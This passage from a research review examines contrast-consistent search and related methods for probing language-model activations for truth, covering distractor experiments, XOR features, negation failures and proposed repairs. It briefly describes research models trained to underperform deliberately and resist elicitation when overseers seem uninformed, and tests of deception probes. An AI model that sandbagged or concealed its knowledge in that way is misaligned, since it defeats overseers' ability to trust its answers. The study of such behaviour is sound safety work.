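Both theorems show that certain probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a weighted sum of activations could express them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The limits matter because a similar result holds for supervised learning. If a classifier can be any function, countless classifiers match every training label and disagree about everything else. Supervised learning works because the classifier is restricted and the training procedure favors some solutions over others, and CCS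 might work for the same reasons. But unlike labels, the CCS loss does not determine the answers even to the training questions.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation, or 4,096 weights for GPT-J. Restricting the probe to weighted sums does not help much when there are fewer training statements than weights, because the probe can usually still fit almost any labelling of them. It would be memorising the labels, and its answers to new questions would be close to random. This is consistent with the finding in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that CCS probes badly overfitted their training data. Roger recommended that later work use more data or stronger regularisation, which discourages a probe from fitting its training set too closely.

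A wrong labelling therefore carries over to new questions only if the model's activations contain the property behind it. If they contain several such properties, which one the probe finds depends on inductive biases, meaning the effects of the prompt, the training procedure and the choice of model. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues concluded that any case for CCS has to be an empirical claim about these biases. They added, slightly less confidently, that inductive biases are hard to trust when the problem is eliciting latent knowledge. They also thought the burden of proof lay with those defending CCS, because nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge and not many other things. That seems fair, since the original argument for CCS was about the loss.

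The paper compares its result with a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues about disentangled representations, in which each independent factor in the data, such as an object's shape or colour, has its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot identify such a representation, because one that mixes all the factors together can account for the data equally well. In both cases, choosing between the alternatives requires something besides the data.

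### How a probe can learn "banana"

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each question's contrast pair, and many CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words. A reader of the forum post objected that this should be impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects only "Banana" assigns both halves a probability of 1 or both a probability of 0. The consistency loss is then 1 for every pair, five times the total loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4.

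Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probes had learned a different feature, which combines the word with the answer label. The combination is an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the conditions are that the text ends in "Banana" and that the answer is "No":

| Answer and word | Word is "Banana" | Answer is "No" | Exactly one of the two |
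|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No, Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a probe outputs the values in the last column, each pair has one 1 and one 0, so the loss is zero. The averaged estimate is 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question. This is the probe from the first theorem, with "ends in Banana" as $h$.

Normalisation removes the answer label, as intended. In the third column, the "Yes" rows average 0 and the "No" rows average 1, so subtracting each group's average leaves only zeros. But in the last column, both groups average ½. Subtracting ½ turns the ones into ½ and the zeros into −½, so the two halves of each pair still differ by as much as before.

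Stronger normalisation may not help, because truth has the same structure. If the question is whether a film review is positive or negative, the completed statement is true when exactly one of two conditions holds: the review is positive, or the answer given is "negative". Shah pointed out that a step that removed every combination of a feature with the answer label would also remove the feature CCS is meant to find.

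A linear probe can read an exclusive or only if the model has a further direction for it, besides those for the word and the answer. If the four rows of the table are drawn as the corners of a square, with the word on one axis and the answer on the other, the two rows with a 1 in the last column are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The reader doubted that a model would compute this combination for an arbitrary word. Shah said that plots of the activations, which were not in the paper, suggested that models did. He speculated that the extra direction is useful because it lets later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum, but he did not claim that models always have one.

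The reader, Marks, then ran experiments to prove Shah wrong and ended up agreeing with him. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) used statements about the locations of cities, some containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features. Probes could do the same for "true" or "false" combined with "banana" or "shed". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe for the Alice combination got no more than about 75% right, which a linear probe can reach without a special direction by classifying three of the four combinations of features correctly. So the direction seems to come from something the model learned, not merely from the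 large size of its activations.

These combined directions accounted for less of the variation than the simple features did, which may be why they rarely interfere with ordinary supervised probes. CCS is more vulnerable to them because it removes one of the simple features, the answer label. Marks mostly tested one model, but the results make the gap between the theorems and actual linear probes look much smaller, at least for properties that are prominent in the text.

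### Features for other agents' beliefs

A random word is a fairly easy distraction to exclude. Researchers could add logical requirements, for instance that a probe rate "A and B" as true only when it rates both A and B as true. Farquhar and colleagues expected that such methods could avoid the most trivial distractions but did not expect them to isolate the model's own knowledge.

Their reason was that language models can simulate people. Suppose a model has a feature for what some person, Alice, believes. Someone who believes a statement normally disbelieves its negation, so this feature satisfies the CCS loss. If Alice's beliefs are coherent, it also satisfies the requirement about "and" and any other law of logic. Satisfying these laws therefore doesn't show whose beliefs a feature represents. Such features would also help a model predict internet text, where political groups, cultures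 and famous people disagree about what is true. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about is one such feature.

The forum post adds a harder case. A very capable AI system might represent an agent that is almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point of interest, because imagining that one is wrong is useful in reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from how it represents other agents' knowledge. A consistency test would then have to detect that difference, and they had tried and failed to design one that did.

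There was little direct evidence for this argument. The team built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tested whether CCS would recover the beliefs that go with it. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. The team listed several possible explanations, including a bug, a model that was too weak and a wrong hypothesis. They still considered the hypothesis about 90–95% likely to be correct, apart from one member who said 75%. This confidence was high given the failed experiment, and it rested almost entirely on the conceptual argument.

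### How many truth-like features there are

Burns had foreseen part of this problem in December 2022, when he wrote that a future model might represent both what is true and what a human would say is true, and that CCS could find either. But he expected few such features, because a model would gain little by computing whether Bill Gates in particular would believe a statement unless the prompt raised the question. He thought researchers could therefore run CCS repeatedly, collect every truth-like feature and choose between them. He guessed that the choice would take one to three bits of information, and said that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not change much.

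He also suggested a way to choose without labels. On a question too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. One reader replied that people are often confident when they are wrong, particularly if they think they have seen all the relevant facts. In the vault example, a person who watches the doctored footage is sure the diamond is there.

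Roger thought even a few thousand truth-like features was an optimistic estimate, and that the number could be exponential in the size of the activations. In his idealised model, each fact has its own coordinate. With three facts, the activations for the first fact and its negation are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the other two follow the same pattern. A probe direction of (1, −1, 1) scores the second fact −1 and its negation +1, so it labels the second fact false and the other two true, without contradiction. Any other combination of plus and minus ones is just as consistent, so there are 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts and 2ᵈ for $d$ facts. A linear probe in this model can therefore express every labelling that the first theorem allows.

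Roger thought real models were more likely to encode facts in groups instead, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. The number of consistent directions would then still grow exponentially, doubling with each group. Another commenter replied that a model cannot have exponentially many features, because its parameters can hold only so much information. Roger answered that he was counting any direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the model computes it separately.

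Burns and Roger were counting different things. Roger's count is the relevant one for Burns's proposal, because a search that uses the CCS loss returns directions. Shortening the list would require a further test of which directions are features the model actually computes. Roger granted that such a test might improve CCS but did not know what it would be.

Farquhar and colleagues sided with Roger on conceptual grounds but admitted they had no solid evidence against a short list. They also doubted that a short list would be enough, because someone would still have to recognise the model's own knowledge on it. They gave a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general would not be directly helpful, and a more than 95% chance that CCS itself would not be. One thing that would change their minds was a loss whose logical structure gave a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own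 knowledge. More than two years later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS alongside newer methods but left more sophisticated consistency properties for others to study.

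## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

The two theorems don't establish which of the permitted features a linear probe will find in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues planted a property in the questions at random, so that it was unrelated to the correct answers, and scored each probe against both the property and the answers. A probe that follows the planted property perfectly gets only about half of the answers right.

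Three of their datasets came from the original paper: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ questions about short passages, and DBpedia texts on fourteen kinds of topic, such as companies, animals and films. They used a fourth, TruthfulQA, in one experiment. They worked with three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it finetuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger model trained only to predict text. In each experiment, they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one. They trained CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard method that sorts points into clusters, here two) on the activations, with 50 random seeds per method.

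Burns and colleagues trained ten CCS probes and kept the one with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of theirs, which shows how much the results depend on the starting weights but departs from the original method. Their ceiling, the accuracy of a supervised probe, is probably too high because they measured it on the probe's training questions, and a probe with thousands of weights can memorise many of those.

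### A random word

The first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla. The ordinary prompt contained a review and ended with a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The modified prompt added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. All three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50% with the extra word. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

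Some of the other CCS probes followed neither the word nor the sentiment. In an interview, Filan (2024) asked Varma, one of the paper's lead authors, what those probes had found. Varma didn't know. The team had read the examples that such probes put on each side and struggled to see a pattern. Varma thought the probes differed because CCS training can settle into many different low-loss solutions, depending on where it starts. Filan also asked whether probes with a lower loss were more likely to find the truth, as the original recipe assumes. Varma thought they were less likely to, and that they had followed the distractor instead. If so, keeping the lowest-loss probe out of ten would have made the problem worse.

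The planted word's effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct answer than with the word, so PCA and k-means still found the answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. Results for T5-11B were much like Chinchilla's on the film reviews and BoolQ, though with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, every unsupervised method was near chance for T5-11B. The word had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. The unsupervised methods could still recover the correct answers from its activations, although some CCS probes detected the word instead.

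Varma guessed that a stray word has such a large effect on Chinchilla because some text on the internet looks normal until a random word appears and then degenerates, perhaps into repetitions of that word. Representing the word prominently would help a model trained only to predict such text. Varma expected stray words to have less effect on models finetuned on instructions, which fits the results for T5-FLAN-XXL.

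Normalisation removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the answer word. CCS was designed in the hope that truth would be the next most prominent difference, but the experiment shows that it need not be. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix for this problem.

### A character's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their entries, so they next planted a more plausible feature. The new prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review and Alice's verdict, which was randomly positive or negative. It ended with "What do you think?", followed by "I think it is positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

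On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. This time the CCS probes were not split. The pattern was the same at every layer the team examined and broadly similar on the other datasets.

For T5-FLAN-XXL, a single mention of Alice's verdict was not enough. The team saw a clear effect only after adding lines such as "She is sure you also think it is positive", and their results for this model use five mentions. Even then, the CCS probes were more divided than on the other models. This matters for how far the finding extends, because nearly all the models people use today have also had instruction tuning.

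In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe might only detect whether the same word appears twice. If Alice's verdict is "positive", the half of the pair that ends in "positive" repeats the word and the other half doesn't. A probe that outputs 1 for a repeated word and 0 otherwise has a CCS loss of zero, and its answers agree with Alice's on every review. Such a probe needs no representation of anyone's opinion, so they did not claim that the probes had found Alice's beliefs, which would have confirmed the worry about simulated characters.

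Varma also suggested in the interview with Filan that the probe may track what the model is about to output. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so the most likely next word after "I think it is" is Alice's word. Later researchers have the same problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that its supervised truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

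Even if one of these explanations is right, CCS still failed in this experiment. It is supposed to recover the truth even when the model's output is misleading, and it did not recover the sentiment of a film review. But the explanations weaken the experiment as evidence that models store the beliefs of simulated characters in a form that CCS can find.

### A character's implied opinion

The third experiment avoided the repeated word. In its prompts, Alice sorts texts by topic, with three worked examples followed by a new text and two possible topics. In the modified version, Alice is an anti-capitalist who refuses to say "company". Given a text about an audio company and the choices "company" and "animal", Alice picks "animal", but she answers correctly on all other topics. The prompt adds that Alice won't say "company" in the next example, but it doesn't give the topic of the final text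 or Alice's choice, so a probe has to combine this description with the text.

Half of the texts were about companies. A probe that follows Alice is therefore right about one half and wrong about the other, so its accuracy would look like chance if the researchers scored all the texts together. They used only the texts on other topics to decide which side of the probe meant "true", then looked at the company texts separately.

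With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, though the same probes did relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer about companies too. Farquhar and colleagues argued that these two methods are still sensitive to the modified prompt, because a plot of the activations shows separate clusters for companies and other topics. The plot seems to be weak evidence for this, since the model would have to distinguish companies from other topics to answer correctly, and the distinction did not mislead either method.

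What counts as correct is also a problem here. Each completed prompt ends in a sentence like "Alice says 'Choice 1'", which comes after a statement that Alice won't say "company" in the next example. Read literally, the final sentence is true when it names the wrong topic. A probe that follows Alice could therefore be tracking whether that sentence is true, but the researchers scored it on the topic of the text.

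The effect did not appear in the instruction-tuned model, where probes were accurate with either prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that repeating Alice's opinion would produce the effect, as it had before, but left testing this to future work.

Their failed attempt to find the beliefs of political groups, described earlier, used prompts in which no character stated anything explicitly. At least some of the probes did not generalize from the statements used to train them to those used to interpret them, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from the failure either way. The experimental evidence that CCS finds a character's beliefs therefore comes from the experiments with Alice, and mainly from one model.

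### The wording of the prompt, and agreement with PCA

The remaining two experiments did not plant a distracting feature. In one, the team paired each TruthfulQA question with a true or a false answer and asked whether the answer was true, using three versions of the prompt. The default had no instructions. The "literal" version had instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" version gave the same instructions to a Professor Smith. The wording came from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so the team did not tailor it to produce a result.

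On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with either of the others, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the T5 models, and on T5-11B the methods were mostly at chance with all three prompts. Farquhar and colleagues argued that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter.

One could reasonably defend CCS by pointing out that Burns and colleagues had said it works only if the model evaluates whether the input is true, and that an instruction to avoid myths might cause the model to do this. But CCS doesn't determine which prompt to use. The team that tested the professor prompt knew it was better because they had the correct answers. Someone with questions that nobody can answer would get different results from different prompts and have no obvious way to choose between them.

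In the last experiment, they counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ whose errors are unrelated agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

If both are 80% accurate, this gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than the formula predicts. They took this to support Emmons's view that the consistency condition does little, and to suggest that other unsupervised methods might fail in similar ways. However, some questions are harder than others, so even two quite different methods will tend to make mistakes on the same ones and agree more often than the formula predicts. The comparisons of accuracy and loss described earlier are better evidence about the consistency condition.

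Farquhar and colleagues offered their modified prompts and second scores as sanity checks for future methods. Anyone who proposes a new way to extract knowledge can add a distractor to the prompts and report how well the method predicts both the distractor and the truth. This requires only existing datasets and some extra text. A method that fails has clearly found something other than knowledge, but one that passes could still fail with distractors that its designers didn't try.

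### Statements with "not" in them

Six months earlier, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had obtained similar results with a distractor that occurs in ordinary language. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they tested both supervised probes and CCS on statements and their negations, using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

For the supervised part, they rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to classify activations as true or false. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and nearly all were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on a subject left out of training, first in the original form ("The earth orbits the sun") and then with negated versions ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). Afterwards they trained new probes on more data, which included the affirmative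 versions of the test statements and a set of labelled negations from a different subject. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Subject | Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Scientific facts | fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Scientific facts | eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
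| Companies | last | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Companies | fourth from last | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | eighth from last | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six scores in the "Negated" column are below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right. With 82.1% on the originals, it would score about 18% on the negations. The actual score was 37.3%, so the word had some effect on the probe's answers, but too little to bring its accuracy up to chance.

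Levinstein and Herrmann were surprised that the extra training helped so little. Some of that training may have hurt the probes' performance. The probes had now been trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true", and the test contained an almost identical sentence whose correct label was "false". A probe that had memorised its training statements would get many such sentences wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negations in the training data would produce better probes, and they concluded only that these probes had learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

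For CCS, they made contrast pairs from the statements and their negations instead of from "Yes" and "No" answers. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, depending on the training run. Since the scoring keeps the better of the two readings, 50% is the lowest score possible. The average probabilities in their detailed results show what most of the probes had learned:

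| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average for statements without "not" | Average for statements with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At the first two layers, the probes rated almost every affirmative statement true and almost every negated one false, although only about half of each group was true. Their loss was a small fraction of the 0.2 that a constant answer achieves. These CCS probes were therefore hardly accurate despite their low loss, the reverse of the earlier reanalysis, in which probes could be accurate with a high loss. At the eighth layer from the end, the probes lowered the loss in some other way that was also unrelated to truth.

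Normalisation should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann applied it. The likely reason it failed is that the probes in the table were not linear. They had a hidden layer of 100 units. After normalisation, the average activation $\tilde{\phi}$ of each group is zero, so a linear probe's average score, before it becomes a probability, is the same for both:

$$E[\theta^T \tilde{\phi}(x^+) + b] = E[\theta^T \tilde{\phi}(x^-) + b] = b$$

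A linear probe could hardly give one group an average probability of 0.97 and the other 0.04 under that constraint. A network with a hidden layer can use other differences between the groups, such as how the numbers in an activation vary together. Levinstein and Herrmann reported low accuracy across the methods they tried, so linear probes may well be inaccurate too, though they probably don't learn the specific shortcut in the table.

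They granted that a better form of normalisation might hide the negation, but thought that the approach would still have a conceptual problem. Take any property $P$ that a statement might have, such as being commonly believed. The probability that a statement $x$ is true and has the property, and the probability that it is false or lacks the property, always add up to one:

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

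A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for "true". Requiring probes to obey the other laws of probability too would rule out some properties, but many besides truth would remain. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a related result about the CCS loss.

Supervised probes can also learn the wrong feature. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and those statements also tend to be easy to look up, socially acceptable and widely believed. A probe that learned "true and easy to verify online" would score just as well on such data as one that learned truth alone. Researchers can remove one of these overlaps, but removing all of them would require labels for statements that nobody can label with confidence.

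### What failed probes imply about belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that these results do not show that language models lack anything like beliefs. Some critics had claimed that a system that only predicts the next word cannot be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Likewise, tracking what is true could help a model predict text. They regarded whether and when it does as largely an empirical question.

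They also warned against the opposite mistake of reading a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If a probe gives 0.6 and 0.4 to the two halves of a pair, the outputs add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero and the confidence loss is 0.4², or 0.16. Changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.0001, however uncertain the model may be. At best, the outputs show which statements a model treats as true.

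Even an accurate probe might not report a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compared such a probe to a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can be right every time by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle believes the original predictions and buys shares according to them. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent the property. Probe accuracy provides evidence only about the first condition. Li and colleagues provided evidence about the second with steering experiments, in which they changed the activations and observed the effect on the answers.

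Farquhar and colleagues mostly set this debate aside. They wrote that, whether or not a model has beliefs, something in its weights leads to consistently successful predictions, and they wanted access to it. That may be enough for a safety tool, but it doesn't make the task any easier, because what a simulated character thinks can also help to predict text.

### Planted and natural distractors

A single planted word is enough to refute the claim that CCS finds truth because few other features are consistent under negation. But these experiments don't show how often CCS fails on unaltered data. The planted features were close to ideal for causing failure because they appeared in every prompt, divided the questions evenly and had no relation to the answers. On the original paper's unaltered datasets, CCS's accuracy was well above chance on average, so in many of them something close to truth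 must have been prominent enough to find.

The appendix of the DeepMind paper describes a distractor that the team does not seem to have intended. For the implied-opinion experiment, they had made half of the texts about companies. On T5-11B, CCS was then much more accurate on those texts than on other topics, where it got only about 60% right, even with the ordinary prompt in which Alice answers everything correctly. The team concluded that the probe had mostly learned whether a text was about a company, a property that the composition of the dataset had made prominent.

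More recent studies have applied the same kind of test to supervised probes on newer models. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, an actor's lines or a medieval peasant character's answers. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. The most thorough test is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 8,916 responses from three instruction-tuned models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist.

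In that dataset, the instructions alone reveal which answers are false. To remove the clue, the researchers also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's instructions, and many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed. They then built three datasets, in each of which truth conflicts with one other property: how likely the model is to give an answer, whether the answer agrees with a character's private belief, or whether it obeys an instruction. One question in the instruction dataset asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are the correct number in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, so neither labels nor instruction tuning removes the problem. The likelihood test also shows that Varma's suspicion about next-word prediction was reasonable for probes in general.

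Canavan and colleagues argued that standard evaluations are too optimistic because their datasets rarely contain a feature more salient than truth. They first tested this by planting features in school mathematics problems, where the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions. In some versions, a character in the prompt endorsed one solution at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense. The methods became less accurate as the planted feature became more salient. There is less evidence from unaltered text.

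They then tested the methods on two datasets in which the competing features were already present. The first contains political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political stance. The prompt asked for one or the other, but most methods found the political stance in both cases. The second contains comments from news sites, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different trait, such as sexual explicitness. The researchers hadn't inserted a distractor in either dataset, but they had picked datasets where they expected one. Estimating how often this happens in actual use would require a representative sample of the questions people want such probes to answer, and we have no correct answers to score a probe against for the most important of those questions.

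## Attempts to repair unsupervised probing

In the forum post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues listed three results that would make them more optimistic about finding knowledge through consistency. The first was evidence from a model's inner workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from that of the agents it simulates. The second was an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The third was an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

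They thought this last result was the most relevant to their disagreement with Burns and colleagues. High accuracy on a dataset doesn't show that a probe has found the model's own knowledge, because a simulated person may agree with the human raters on most of the questions. They asked for better testbeds and disagreed among themselves about how tractable the problem is.

A method could be useful without achieving any of this. It would improve on CCS if it reliably ignored stray words and other irrelevant properties of the text. Farquhar and colleagues described this as a lower bar that is still hard to meet. Most of the repairs researchers tried between 2023 and 2026 had this more modest aim.

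### Models finetuned to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced a testbed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, which appeared in the same month as the DeepMind paper. They finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he accepts 78 for 23 + 45. In the capitals task, he accepts a region's largest city as its capital. The team finetuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

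Their main test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can label only simple cases and the model's output is wrong on the others. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test, a supervised one that used contrast pairs, scored 0.79. The share of the gap it recovered was:

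$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

(The paper's figure, calculated from unrounded scores, is 75%.) On questions no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. The most encouraging result for truth probes in this period was therefore that the correct answer could often be read from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one.

CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions from Alice. Because neither method needs labels, Mallen and colleagues also trained them on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, as the methods' inventors intended. The share recovered fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA, and the researchers concluded that neither method benefits directly from being unsupervised. The share may have fallen because the full data mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's, which gives the probes another prominent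 feature to find.

In later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed what the model was about to output, so they learned Bob's errors in Bob's prompts. CCS and PCA had the advantage of rarely doing this. Mallen and colleagues thought that a supervised method that also tended to avoid it might be better than either.

CCS was also sensitive to wording on these models. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a task followed one template, but none of it (−1%) with a mixture of at least ten templates. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the figure to 52%.

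These results show that information about the truth survives when the model answers as Bob, but they don't establish that the model stores its own knowledge separately from simulated knowledge. The finetuning also made the truth identical to what Alice would say, so a probe that represents Alice's answers would get full marks in Bob's prompts while reporting a simulated character's beliefs. Researchers can use the testbed to compare methods objectively, because they know both the right answers and the errors, but they can't use it to determine whether a successful probe has found the model's own knowledge or Alice's.

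The models also had no reason to conceal anything. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to underperform deliberately when the overseer appears not to know the answer, to resist attempts to extract it, and to keep the underlying ability. Eliciting answers from their strongest model was much harder than eliciting them from earlier testbeds.

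### Adding paraphrases

Besides respecting negation, a truth probe should give the same score to sentences that mean the same thing. In spring 2023, before the DeepMind paper, researchers at EleutherAI (an open-source AI research group) and elsewhere tried to make CCS more reliable by adding the second requirement. They called the method VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

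VINC-S builds on PCA, which, as Emmons had pointed out, already rewards a form of consistency. The team wrote out each statement in several paraphrases and gave every possible direction $w$ a total score:

$$S(w) = \alpha\,S_{\text{conf}} + \beta\,S_{\text{inv}} + \gamma\,S_{\text{cons}} + \sigma\,S_{\text{sup}}$$

The confidence term is high when the probe's outputs vary a lot between statements, and the invariance term is high when they vary little between paraphrases of the same statement. The consistency term is high when the two halves of a contrast pair get opposite outputs. The optional last term uses labels and is high when the average true statement and the average false one are far apart. The four weights set how much each term counts. Because every term is quadratic in $w$, standard linear algebra gives the best direction exactly, without random starting weights or repeated runs.

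The team published the method in May 2024, about a year after the original work, with results on the quirky models. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for the plain difference between the averages of true and false statements and 0.611 for PCA. All the best settings included the variance term, which the team had originally suspected would be useless because nothing about truth implies it. Negation consistency made the probes worse, and none of the best settings included it. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most.

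In its write-up, EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful because it found no evidence that any of the methods generalised predictably better. The team shared the write-up for transparency and suggested trying paraphrases again on more capable models.

Even a large gain would not have answered the conceptual objection. Paraphrase invariance excludes features tied to particular words, but someone who believes a statement normally believes its paraphrases too. Alice's beliefs would therefore pass this test, as they pass the negation test.

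### Removing the distractor before probing

Another approach keeps the CCS loss but changes the activations it is computed on. Laurito, Maiya and three co-authors proposed this in July 2024 in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They started from the observation that ordinary normalisation removes the signal from the answer word but leaves the signal from its combination with a distractor such as "Banana".

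Their procedure first averages the activations of the two halves of each pair. This should cancel whatever is opposite in the halves, including which one is true, while whatever they share, such as the added word, remains. A clustering algorithm then sorts these averages into groups, without a preset number of groups. The procedure then normalises the "Yes" and "No" versions within each group instead of over the whole dataset, and runs CCS or PCA on the result.

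In the banana example, the combined feature has the same average in the "Yes" and "No" versions over the whole dataset, so ordinary normalisation doesn't remove it. But within the "Banana" group, the feature is 1 in every "Yes" version and 0 in every "No" version. Subtracting each version's average within the group therefore reduces the feature to zero, and the same happens in the "Shed" group. Information about truth remains because the correct answer varies within each group.

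The team repeated the DeepMind experiments, mainly on Mistral 7B. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for film reviews with distractors:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

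For random words, the method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and it also helped on five other models. The replication only partly reproduced the original finding. On Mistral 7B, most CCS probes were near chance on the actual sentiment, but few followed Alice's stated opinion. Probes on other models followed her opinion more often, but the effect was weaker than the DeepMind paper had reported. The team could not reproduce the result for Alice's implied opinion on any of three models. CCS was accurate on all three with either normalisation.

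Cluster normalisation did not reduce the effect of the prompt. On a dataset of common claims, many of them misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with the instructions to Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. This test had no distractor for the method to remove, and the researchers stated that it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of an agent the model simulates.

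The method also assumes that the averaged activations contain no information about the correct answer. The researchers thought this held in practice but might need more study. As the earlier calculation about unbalanced data showed, if every correct answer in a group is "Yes", subtracting the averages removes the truth signal. Both halves of a pair share the film review's sentiment, so a clustering algorithm that separated positive reviews from negative ones would remove the signal the probe is meant to find.

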